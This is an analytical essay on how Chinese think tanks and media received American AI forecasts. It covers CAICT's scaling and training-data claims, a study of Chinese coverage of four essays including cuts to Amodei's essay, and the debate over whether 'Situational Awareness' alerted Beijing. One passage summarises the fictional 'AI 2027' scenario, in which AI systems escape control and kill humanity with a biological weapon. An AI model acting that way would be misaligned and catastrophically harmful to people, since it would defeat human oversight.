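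CAICT goes further in its January 2026 survey, writing that scaling is unlikely to bring a qualitative change in the short term and that developers will make progress by refining how models run. It cites three Chinese models with about a trillion parameters each: Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Ant Group's Ling-1T. None of them, it argues, brought a breakthrough like OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

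This evidence is weak because CAICT gives the size of the three models but not their training compute. DeepSeek, which knows its own compute, had drawn the opposite conclusion a month earlier and planned a larger run.

CAICT's forecast for cluster power is also hard to reconcile with its view of scaling. If more compute brings little, companies would seem to have no reason to multiply the power of their clusters 74-fold in three years. CAICT would probably answer that much of the new capacity will run models for users, since it names inference demand as one reason for the investment. That would explain the growth in total capacity, but it is a weaker reason to concentrate so much power in single clusters, since a company can serve its users from several sites.

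CAICT measures model capabilities with its own benchmark, FactTesting (方升). By that measure, the overall ability of leading language models rose 30% between the end of 2024 and December 2025. Chinese models were about level with foreign ones in basic skills but clearly behind in reasoning. CAICT's survey doesn't use the best-known Western series on AI capabilities, which comes from METR, an American nonprofit that estimates the longest tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people.

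CAICT had also used a Chinese trend figure before it credited Epoch. In the December 2024 report, CAICT wrote that the "knowledge density" of models doubles every eight months on average. As an example, it compared GPT-3 with one of ModelBest's MiniCPM models, which it said performed as well with 2.4 billion parameters. CAICT called this an 86-fold gain, but GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are about 73 times as many. The "densing law", published the same month, had a doubling time less than half as long. CAICT's trend figures deserve some caution, whether they come from China or abroad.

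### Training data and the Qwen example

The other two figures are about data. The first, which CAICT compiled from Epoch data, shows the size of training sets from 1950 to 2025. CAICT writes that early models learned from between 10² and 10⁶ pieces of data. After 2010, graphics chips and the growth of the internet pushed training sets past 10¹⁰, and they later reached 10¹⁴. Recent models such as GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini are approaching 10¹⁵, according to CAICT.

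The last number, 10¹⁵, looks wrong. CAICT gives no unit, but language models learn from tokens, and CAICT's own paper on data centres gives 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, some seventy times less than that. The error doesn't affect the argument much, since CAICT only needs the series to show that training sets are still growing.

The second figure shows what CAICT calls data density, the ratio of training tokens to parameters that DeepMind had put at about 20. CAICT finds that it rose from 2020 to 2023 and then peaked and fell, and illustrates the fall with two models from Alibaba:

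- Qwen2.5-32B learned from about 18 trillion tokens and has 32.5 billion parameters, so its density is about 554.
- Qwen3-Max learned from 36 trillion tokens and has about a trillion parameters, so its density is about 36, one fifteenth as much.

The comparison mostly shows that one model is about thirty times the size of the other. Alibaba doubled its training text between the two generations. If it had trained a 32.5-billion-parameter model on the newer text, the density would have risen to about 1,100. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which appears in CAICT's paper on data centres, has a density of 153. CAICT concedes that the measure suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, and doesn't apply as well to other designs.

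CAICT concludes that the industry no longer relies only on more data per parameter, and will have to choose its data better and improve how models learn from it. That may well be right, but these two models aren't evidence for it. They are also an odd example of foreign influence, because Alibaba published the token counts itself. If CAICT took the counts from Epoch's database, it credited a foreign source for Chinese figures.

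### When the public text runs out

Epoch's best-known forecast about data is that language models will use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch estimates this stock at around 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, and projects the growth of training sets forward until the largest one is as big as the stock.

Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, about an eighth of the 300 trillion that Epoch estimates for the stock. If Alibaba continued to double its training text every year, it would reach 300 trillion in about three years, in 2028. If the stock were three times larger or smaller than Epoch thinks, that date would move later or earlier by only about a year and a half, because training sets grow so quickly.

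The forecast also makes CAICT's figure of 10¹⁵ unlikely, because a training set of that size would be three times Epoch's estimate of all usable public text.

In the December 2024 report, CAICT wrote that "some research" predicts that training will exhaust the text on the internet by 2026. It didn't name the research, but Epoch is the most likely source. In the first version of its forecast, from 2022, Epoch expected high-quality text to run out before 2026, and journalists repeated the date widely. By the time CAICT wrote, Epoch had published a newer range with 2026 at its early end, so CAICT's readers got the most alarming year without the uncertainty. CAICT probably took the date from the press or from the older paper.

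CAICT used the prediction to introduce synthetic data, text that models generate for training other models. It then cited a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 60% of the data used for AI would be synthetic in 2024, and described how Nvidia had generated more than 98% of the data for refining one of its models, starting from about 20,000 examples that people had written. Nvidia's public work showed Chinese laboratories that the method was practical, whether or not they believed that the text would run out by 2026.

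The dates make it very unlikely that Epoch's forecast shaped the main decisions in China's data policy. In April 2020 the central leadership named data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In June 2022 a Party commission under Xi Jinping approved twenty measures on data rights and data trading. Epoch published its first forecast that autumn, and the government published the measures in December. The National Data Administration, which coordinates this work, opened in October 2023, by which time the leadership had been treating data as an economic resource for more than three years.

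Epoch's forecast concerns public text, mostly from the web, whereas Chinese policy aims to make hospitals, factories, banks and government offices share data that the public can't see. A shortage of web text would make this data more valuable, and an official could cite the forecast to argue for moving faster. But the forecast wouldn't help the official persuade a hospital to share its records or judge their quality.

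CAICT has better information on that last question than any foreign forecaster. It assessed industry datasets at several large state-owned companies and described the results in the January 2026 survey. Some datasets had missing details or repeated content, and others had little to do with the business they were meant to serve. Many came from a single source or contained formatting and logical errors. CAICT regards this poor quality as the bottleneck that keeps specialised models out of Chinese industry.

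## How Chinese media reported four American essays on advanced AI

CAICT writes for officials and planners. Most other people in China who come across American predictions about AGI do so in technology and financial news, on WeChat or on Zhihu. The main evidence on what they find there is a study by Calvin Duff, published by AI Frontiers in May 2026. Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical who studied Cantonese and written Chinese for two years before a posting to Hong Kong. He did the research on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute.

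### Sixty-one articles and threads

Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on "AI 2027" and three other American essays with different recommendations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "Situational Awareness" for a government project like the one that built the atomic bomb, to keep the United States ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can deter one another from building superintelligence. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei lists the dangers he expects from what he calls powerful AI and proposes defences.

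| Essay | Published | Chinese sources | Estimated readers | Sources that mention US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | June 2024 | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | About half (both essays together) |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | March 2025 | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | About half (both essays together) |
| "AI 2027" | April 2025 | About 21 | Over 1 million | 60% |
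| "The Adolescence of Technology" | January 2026 | About 21 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| All four | | 61 | | 43% |

Duff counts "over 20" articles for each of the last two essays, and his total implies 42 for the two combined. He gives no separate figures for how many sources mentioned competition when covering the first two essays, but his other percentages imply about 10 of the 19.

The readership figures are rough. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Zhihu threads on Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views, so the other twenty or so sources would have needed to average about 36,000 each for the total to reach a million. That is plausible for WeChat accounts with millions of followers. The total counts someone who opened two WeChat summaries and a Zhihu thread three times, but it also misses some views because WeChat stops showing exact numbers once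 an article passes 100,000. Even a million readers would be only about one in a thousand of China's internet users.

Many Chinese readers of the four essays were probably investors. Sina Finance, the investor forum Xueqiu, the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald and the financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) all covered the essays extensively. About a year after it came out, "Situational Awareness" attracted a second wave of articles because of the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. State bodies took much less interest. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet, covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". Duff found no other state-affiliated coverage.

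Duff suggests that the later essays drew more articles because advanced AI has become a bigger subject in China, perhaps partly because of DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Four essays are too few to show a trend, and "Superintelligence Strategy", which came out just after that success, drew the fewest articles. Chinese authors and platforms also delete old posts, so some of the 2024 coverage of "Situational Awareness" may have disappeared before Duff searched for it. The best evidence for his view is that Amodei's essay drew as many articles in less than four months as "AI 2027" had in a year.

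Duff doesn't compare coverage of the essays with coverage of other technology news, such as the release of a new model, so it is hard to judge whether twenty articles is a lot. The four essays he studied are also only part of what Chinese readers see. In February 2026 the American entrepreneur Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening", a warning that the public underestimates AI. NetEase's *AI正在创造更聪明的AI* ("AI is creating smarter AI") reproduces it in English and Chinese side by side, so readers can check the translation. Nobody seems to have published a later count, or a Chinese-language study of the same coverage.

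### Neutral summaries

Duff found that 52 of the 61 sources (85%) took no position on the essay they described. He calls this serious and sympathetic engagement. His examples include an AI Era article that called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of American controls on chip exports to China. A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in a car that has already broken through the barrier at a cliff, while the people in the back are still discussing where to have dinner. In April 2026 several Chinese sites carried a commentary on a panel held by the American senator Bernie Sanders with two leading Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. The commentary emphasised Sanders's fear of human extinction and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

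Neutrality is weak evidence of sympathy, though. These outlets summarise foreign news every day, and a writer who takes no position may agree with the essay, disagree with it or just be short of time. Duff doesn't report how many of the other nine sources were for or against. He also seems to have classified every source himself, with no second reader to check his judgements, and another reader might well have classed AI Era's admiring summary as favourable.

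### What Chinese editors removed

Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, which Duff considers a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. That difference is too large to be chance, but it is not necessarily due to censorship. The race drives the plot of "AI 2027", while China matters mainly in one of the five categories of risk in Amodei's essay. A Chinese journalist summarizing Amodei's 19,000 words in a page could easily have left that part out for lack of space. Measuring how much Chinese editors avoided the subject would require the same percentage for American summaries.

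Changes to the text are better evidence. A Chinese headhunting firm's translation of Amodei's essay replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". AI Era's shortened timeline of "AI 2027" left out every event involving China. Another of Duff's examples is less convincing. The WeChat account 硅星GenAI wrote about "misuse for seizing power" without naming a government, but Amodei uses that phrase himself as the name of the category, and he introduces it with a dictator or a rogue company as the culprit.

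Full translations are the most informative, because the translator has to decide what to do with every paragraph. Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test* (2026) is the near-complete version that lacks Amodei's paragraph on the Party. It appeared on 29 January, three days after the essay. The American blogger thezvi quotes much of the original in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, so readers can compare the two.

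Amodei ranks the groups he fears could use AI to seize power: first the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with strong AI industries, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Wallstreetcn's version lacks the first entry but still introduces the list as being "in order of severity". It therefore presents democracies as the danger Amodei considers worst, although he wants to arm them with AI against dictatorships.

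Duff writes that the rest of the essay remained intact. However, an English version of Wallstreetcn's article on a brokerage's website lacks two more passages:

- Amodei names four tools of dictatorship: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning by AI. Surveillance is missing from the list. The cut is easy to spot, because a later paragraph still discusses two items on the list, one of them surveillance, and then "the other two".
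- Amodei's call to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Party is missing. The text that follows still attacks the arguments for "this sale", but no longer explains who is selling what to whom.

The brokerage may have made these cuts when it produced the English version, but Wallstreetcn more likely made them, since the passages cover the same subjects as the one Duff noticed. If so, Duff missed two cuts in one of his main examples, and the other sources may contain more.

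Just as surprisingly, Wallstreetcn kept the claims that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips and that Americans have no reason to boost China's AI industry. It also kept the claims that autonomous drones could be crucial in defending Taiwan and that people may no longer be able to accept dictatorship once powerful AI exists. An editor who wanted to protect readers from hostile arguments would have removed all of these. It seems more likely that a person or a sensitive-word filter searched for the Party's name and also removed the passage on surveillance, itself a sensitive subject.

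This supports Duff's view that writers and editors made most of the omissions without instructions from the state. Duff holds this view because the original essays are freely accessible in mainland China and some Chinese articles openly discuss China's part in them. An earlier study of how Chinese sites covered "AI 2027" in its first week also blamed self-censorship. Duff adds that readers of technology news may care more about new technology than about geopolitics.

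These versions give Chinese readers a fairly accurate idea of what American authors expect from AI, but a much vaguer idea of what those authors fear from China. The fears may matter more to an official who wants to understand American intentions.

### What Amodei's essay told Chinese readers

Wallstreetcn also made Amodei's forecast sound more certain. Amodei wrote that powerful AI, meaning systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, could be one or two years away but could also take considerably longer. Wallstreetcn's introduction calls its arrival within one or two years "highly likely". The translation includes his reservations, but many readers will have stopped at the introduction. Epoch's forecast for training data similarly reached CAICT's readers as a single alarming date. Opinion in the United States was much more divided than the introduction suggested. thezvi,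 who worries more about AI than Amodei does, put the chance of such systems by the end of 2027 at less than 10%.

The essay also contains information that outsiders can't observe. Amodei wrote that AI already produced most of Anthropic's code and might be able to build its own successor without human help in one or two years. He also wrote that the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of those models. A Chinese developer considering similar filters could use this figure in its budget.

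Wallstreetcn included all these claims, so they reached people who don't read English. Among engineers, they were new only to those who hadn't read the original or Anthropic's earlier publications. Anyone who followed Amodei already knew the forecast, because he had written in an earlier essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", that powerful AI might be very near. He repeated the point in 2026.

### "Superintelligence Strategy" in China

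*Superintelligence Strategy* is a policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It assumes that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. McKay, in *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, explains that this could mean cyberattacks or physical attacks on AI infrastructure, such as data centres. If each side expects such an attack, neither gains from racing to build superintelligence, so both hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics of the idea and argues that the right measures can make the incentive to sabotage a rival stable.

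Duff argues that the paper drew only six Chinese articles because deterrence between the United States and China is more sensitive than the powers of future AI and less interesting to technology readers. The paper's form probably mattered too. It sets out a strategy for governments, while "AI 2027", published a month later, tells a story, which gave journalists better material.

The number of articles is a poor measure of whether this paper reached its intended readers. Deterrence requires a few officials and military planners in Beijing, rather than a million WeChat readers, to believe that an attack is possible, and they might have read the paper in English or in an internal digest. The state-backed think tank that discussed the paper is therefore the most interesting item in Duff's study, but he doesn't name it, so readers can't find out which part of the government it advises or whether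 its analysts accepted the argument. The discussion shows that someone at a state-backed institution read and cited the paper, which may have been the first step towards using it.

### Does the coverage influence policymakers and laboratories?

Duff believes that Western authors influence Chinese discussions of AI safety more than they may think. He also suggests that technology commentators may sway government. He bases this on research by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, into how academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into rulemaking.

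His view counts show that people were exposed to the essays, and he found 61 sources that discussed them. His data don't show whether anyone used the essays or changed a decision because of them. He reports no interviews with officials or engineers, and no plan, budget or regulation that refers to any of the essays. His sample comes from the public web, so it also leaves out private WeChat groups and internal briefings, where one would expect to find any influence on decisions.

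The Chinese coverage probably made little difference to laboratory staff, who can read the essays earlier in English. All four essays appeared before the 2026 tour on which Lambert found Chinese researchers less likely than Americans to have opinions about long-term risks. Those researchers may have read the essays and been unmoved, or they may have been unwilling to discuss them with strangers.

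Officials depend more on Chinese media, but they also have advisers. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes Gao Wen, who sits on several senior science advisory bodies and was then the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Gao had written and lectured about catastrophic risks from AI, yet it was unclear at first whether such concerns were reaching government deliberations. The influence of an anonymous WeChat summary is much harder to trace. Carnegie published its account in August 2024, when only the first of the four essays had come out, so some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risk before the other three appeared.

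AI Frontiers has a stake in this subject. It also published Hendrycks's defence of "Superintelligence Strategy", and its contributors would like Western work on AI safety to find readers in China. This is a reason to be careful with the claim about influence, but hardly a reason to doubt the counts, which were least favourable to Hendrycks's own paper.

Duff's practical advice needs much less evidence than his claim about influence. He suggests that Western participants in talks with China, whether between governments or private experts, can assume that technically minded Chinese participants already know the main arguments about advanced AI, and can spend more time on rules and agreements. Widespread exposure is enough to justify that advice, but it doesn't guarantee that the Chinese side has read the passages about China, which Western participants may have to raise themselves.

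## Situational Awareness and the worry that it would alert China

"Situational Awareness" drew fewer Chinese articles than "AI 2027" or Amodei's essay, but it started a sharper debate about whether an American forecast could do harm in China. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay on a free website that Chinese leaders could read. In it, he argued that superintelligence will decide the balance of power and that those leaders had probably not yet understood this.

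OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, two months before he published *Situational Awareness*. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a document about safety research, and the company treated this as a leak (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis). Readers could therefore suspect that his 165 pages contained company secrets. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that he drew only on "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip", and the origins of his claims largely support this.

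### Counting orders of magnitude

The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, makes its forecast by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate, which has the same effect as buying more chips. He multiplies the two gains to get "effective compute". He also includes "unhobbling", techniques that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it work through a problem step by step, but gives no yearly rate for these.

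Four years at these rates would multiply effective compute by 10,000. His best guess for the end of 2027 is closer to 100,000, with a range of 1,000 to a million, apparently because he allows for a cluster costing more than $100 billion. He estimates that a jump of about that size separated GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compares to a bright high-school student. He thinks another such jump would plausibly bring AGI by 2027, meaning a system that can do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He concedes that progress could stall if labs run out of text and find no substitute.

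Two later chapters concern China. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner claims that American laboratories protect their research so poorly that they will leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that China could still win if it outbuilds the United States and steals the algorithms. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip cost about $17,000 and performed like Nvidia's older A100, so it was only two or three times worse value than an equivalent Nvidia chip. China had also added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. The argument about chips has held up less well than the one about electricity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

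### Public figures, open papers and San Francisco talk

Aschenbrenner credits Epoch AI with nearly all the numbers his count depends on. They include the training compute of GPT-2 (about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP), GPT-3 (3 × 10²³) and GPT-4 (8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵), and the long-run growth of training compute. He also uses Epoch's estimates of algorithmic progress in image recognition and language modelling, and its survey of techniques such as tool use, which found gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more compute.

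Aschenbrenner's growth rate for training compute is lower than his source's. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports that training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022, with a recent trend of four- to fivefold. Over four years, Aschenbrenner's rate multiplies compute by 100, less than half the increase from fourfold annual growth. A Chinese engineer who already used Epoch's data would have had a steeper compute forecast than the essay's.

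*Situational Awareness* estimated that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, which means that the compute needed for a given result halves about every seven months. That estimate has held up well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, one of them Epoch's, with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months.

Most of the rest of "Situational Awareness" comes from open papers and price lists. For example, it supports its case for using more compute on each answer with a 2021 study of the board game Hex. In that study, a small model that used about sixteen times as much compute during play matched a model with ten times the training compute. Aschenbrenner also credits Baidu with one of the first modern papers on scaling laws.

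| Claim in the essay | Where it came from | New to a Chinese laboratory in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 | Epoch AI | No |
| Growth of compute and of algorithmic efficiency | Epoch AI | No |
| Gains from Chinchilla's scaling law, step-by-step reasoning and human feedback | Open papers | No |
| Falling cost of a given level of ability | Public prices | No |
| GPT-4's running cost compared with an older Google model | A "knowledgeable friend" | Possibly |
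| Laboratories betting on reinforcement learning and synthetic data | San Francisco talk | Only as confirmation |
| Plans for clusters costing $100 billion or more | Rumour | The scale, perhaps |
| Poor security at American laboratories | Talk, court papers and a public Google DeepMind document | Little |
| ByteDance's attempts to hire Google's Gemini team | Friends | No |

Aschenbrenner had heard that ByteDance emailed almost everyone named on the Gemini paper and offered them very senior jobs.

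### What a reader could have acted on

The most technical piece of possible inside information is in a footnote. To illustrate falling prices, Aschenbrenner relies on a friend's estimate that Google's 540-billion-parameter Minerva cost two to three times as much to run as GPT-4. If running costs are proportional to the parameters used per token, GPT-4 used roughly 180 to 270 billion per token. OpenAI had kept the number secret, so a rival might have wanted it. But the estimate is rough and comes from an unnamed person, and the parameter count alone doesn't give the training compute.

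Aschenbrenner wrote that laboratories were working on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and self-play to overcome the shortage of training text. He suggested that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning might teach a model to check its work, make plans and search for solutions, so that it could think for the equivalent of months. Three months later OpenAI released o1, which took a similar approach.

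A Chinese laboratory that acted on the essay's hint gained three months at most. It still had to work out which problems to train on, how to reward the model and how large to make it, none of which the essay covers. The general idea wasn't new in China either, since DeepSeek had described its own reinforcement-learning method for mathematics in a February 2024 paper, four months before the essay.

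Situational Awareness might have been more useful to spies than to engineers, because it tells American readers which secrets to protect first and a thief could use the same ranking. Aschenbrenner argues that GPT-4's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model, were worth little without the methods used to build it. He thought the methods then under development would be worth as much as a cluster ten to a hundred times larger, and that many could be explained in an hour's call. RAND, an American think tank, later extended its own work on protecting weights to cover these methods. It noted that they are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

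Chinese theft of AI secrets began before Situational Awareness was published, though. Aschenbrenner's main example is a Google engineer whom American prosecutors accused of copying AI code into Apple's Notes program, saving it as PDFs and uploading it to his own account in 2022 and 2023. Aschenbrenner expected a major leak within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The public record doesn't settle whether it happened, since a successful theft might never become public.

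### Could publishing the essay start the race?

Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, made the best-known case against the essay soon after it appeared. He mainly feared that American policymakers would come to treat AI as a military matter and that Beijing would then copy them. He was less concerned that Xi Jinping would read the essay.

His argument depends on a distinction between states that follow a "logic of consequences", working out what would make them powerful and doing it, and states that follow a "logic of appropriateness", looking at what their peers are doing. Hanania thinks China usually does the latter, and cites biotechnology as evidence. China could have tried to raise its population's intelligence through selective breeding or gene editing, but it sent He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, to prison for three years after Western ethicists protested.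 Hanania attributes this to the fact that no Western government was treating genetic enhancement as a security issue. He also traces China's communism, market reform and one-child policy to Western ideas.

He also argues that if superintelligence is only two or three years away, China has little time to start a crash programme, and Americans should avoid giving it a reason to start one. He thinks the laboratories should improve their security quietly.

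When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the worry that *Situational Awareness* would alert China, Aschenbrenner called it a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read the essay. His chapter on security strengthens the objection. There he writes that the "saving grace" is that the Party probably doesn't yet believe in AGI and so isn't making its most extreme efforts to steal it. The essay would remove that protection if it convinced the Party. He expected the Party to be convinced anyway as AI began to replace programmers and companies reached valuations of $10 trillion, in which case the essay could only make this happen sooner.

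*Situational Awareness* also includes a story that helps separate alerting China by revealing a technical fact from alerting it by persuasion. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor, but reluctantly withheld his measurements. A German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure that would have corrected the error, so the German bomb project turned to heavy water, which proved a serious mistake. The essay contains no figure of that kind, so the worry must be about persuasion.

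The usual reply to Hanania is that China was already reading everything. This is right about information, since Chinese researchers and state analysts follow foreign work closely. But the surprise that ChatGPT caused in China had shown that people can read research without being convinced by it. An essay that joined known facts into an alarming story could in principle have persuaded readers whom the facts alone had not.

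The dates give little support to the idea that *Situational Awareness* alerted China. American officials had treated AI as a security matter well before the essay appeared in June 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces this back to 2017, when, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The first broad American controls on chip exports came in October 2022, twenty months before the essay. If Beijing takes its cue from Washington, those controls were a much stronger signal than anything Aschenbrenner wrote.

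The American signals that might have alerted China grew stronger after *Situational Awareness*. In November 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, an idea that Aschenbrenner's essay had brought into the mainstream, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Yet in May 2026 Transformer reported that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. Almost two years had passed since the essay, about as long as Hanania thought China would need to go without reacting. A secret programme could exist, but one on the scale Aschenbrenner described would need power stations and enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

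Hanania's mechanism may still work in smaller ways. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the American think tank New America, attended a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this line made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. That is only one person's remark, but it describes a government document having the effect Hanania predicted.

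### China as a fast follower

The pseudonymous American essayist Gwern had a different reason to doubt that China was racing. In a comment on Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a criticism of the congressional commission, Gwern called China as a whole a "fast follower", a term Lambert later used for its laboratories. Larks (2024) reposted the comment in November as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern relied partly on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had just returned from China and called its scientific culture "mafia"-like.

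Hsu's own account was less reassuring because it suggested that people in Beijing cared about the race for AGI. The investors and technologists he met there were quietly confident that China would not fall far behind, and he spoke of national plans to build the data centres and chips it needed.

If Gwern is right that China is a fast follower, Aschenbrenner's essay could hardly have alerted it, because fast followers wait for a working product. The events that followed fit this view. In June 2024 the essay pointed toward models that reason at length before they answer, and it drew no visible response from China. OpenAI released such a model, o1, in September, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, on 20 January 2025.

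But R1 also raises a difficulty for Gwern (2024), who had asked where China's home-grown breakthroughs were. OpenAI had not published o1's recipe, so DeepSeek had to work much of it out itself. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* criticises the people who had dismissed the Chinese threat. One of them replied that it wasn't clear R1 had proved Gwern wrong. R1 can't settle this, because both a fast follower and a racer would have built it.

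The four-month gap is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what those who want to race would do if they reached AGI a year or two before China and China was about to catch up. Aschenbrenner's answer was that a lead of about two years would give Americans time to make their systems safe and then offer China a deal. China would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. With a lead of only a month or two, he wrote, there would be no room for safety at all. Four months is much closer to that shorter lead, although R1 matched one kind of model and its timing doesn't show how close the two countries would be at AGI.

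### Chinese readers and the hedge fund

American newspapers and websites covered the essay within weeks. On 23 June 2024 Axios listed its main claims in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, including the claim about a leak to the Chinese Communist Party. In China, AI Frontiers found the most extensive coverage of it and the other American essays mostly in financial outlets.

The second wave of Chinese interest came about a year after publication, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund made people go back to the essay to find out what he had known. This interest had little to do with AGI as a danger. The fund, Situational Awareness LP, invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion by May 2026.

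The Chinese cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher published a late example, a condensed version of the essay, on 10 May 2026. *A comprehensive guide to the next decade* (giantcutie666, 2026) presents the essay as an "AI investment bible" and opens by claiming that anyone who understood it last year must be financially free by now. It also calls Aschenbrenner a teenage genius. He graduated from Columbia University at nineteen, in 2021, but was about 22 when he wrote the essay.

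The summary is otherwise fairly full, and it keeps a passage on a possible attack on Taiwan around 2027. Its mistakes make the forecast more dramatic. It gives the growth of effective compute as tenfold every six months, but a 100,000-fold increase in four years works out to tenfold about every ten months. It also repeats, as a near certainty, that key breakthroughs will leak to China "within the next 12 to 24 months", and doesn't mention that the 24 months would be over in a few weeks.

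Aschenbrenner had invited investors to read him this way by complaining in the essay that barely anyone was "pricing all this in". His most useful claim for them was that electricity would limit the largest clusters more than chips would. Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner made this claim about six months before the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie published its headline numbers, and that it later became the common view in the industry. In the Chinese summary, clusters reach 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. The first figure was nearly right, judging by the size of xAI's Colossus 2.

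A Chinese planner could have used the same claim, because China is good at building power stations. CAICT made a very similar argument in January 2026, but drew on Epoch AI and Elon Musk rather than the essay. Investors are therefore the Chinese readers most likely to have acted on the essay, by buying shares in power or chip companies. The second wave of articles was written for them, though nobody has published evidence of what they bought.

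## AI 2027 in Chinese: the first week and after

Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese leaders probably did not yet believe in AGI. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, ten months after his essay, gives a date for when they will. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it as a story with dated events about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

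### China's part in the scenario

OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that speeds up AI research. By March 2027 its models write code better than its best engineers, and by the end of the year they surpass people at every task. The story has two endings. In one, both countries keep racing and the AI systems wipe out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

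In AI 2027, China is short of chips from the start. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary of the Communist Party, who has always distrusted software companies, now commits fully to AGI. He makes Chinese AI labs share their research and begins merging them into one project under DeepCent, in a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model in under two hours. The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

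AI 2027 presented its scenario as one possible future. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. They also thought events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.

### Nine items from the first days

The first Chinese summaries appeared within a day of AI 2027's release. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a LessWrong post of 30 April 2025 by pseudonymous researchers, describes nine items. The researchers searched news outlets, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, mainly for the period from 4 to 7 April, and used an AI research tool to find sites they had missed. They read each item closely, so the post is good evidence of how Chinese writers handled particular passages, but nine items are too few to show how common each treatment was.

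| Item | April 2025 | Views | China's part in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Era article on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | 4 | Unknown | Missing from the timeline |
| Zhihu thread | 4 | 155,480 | Debated openly |
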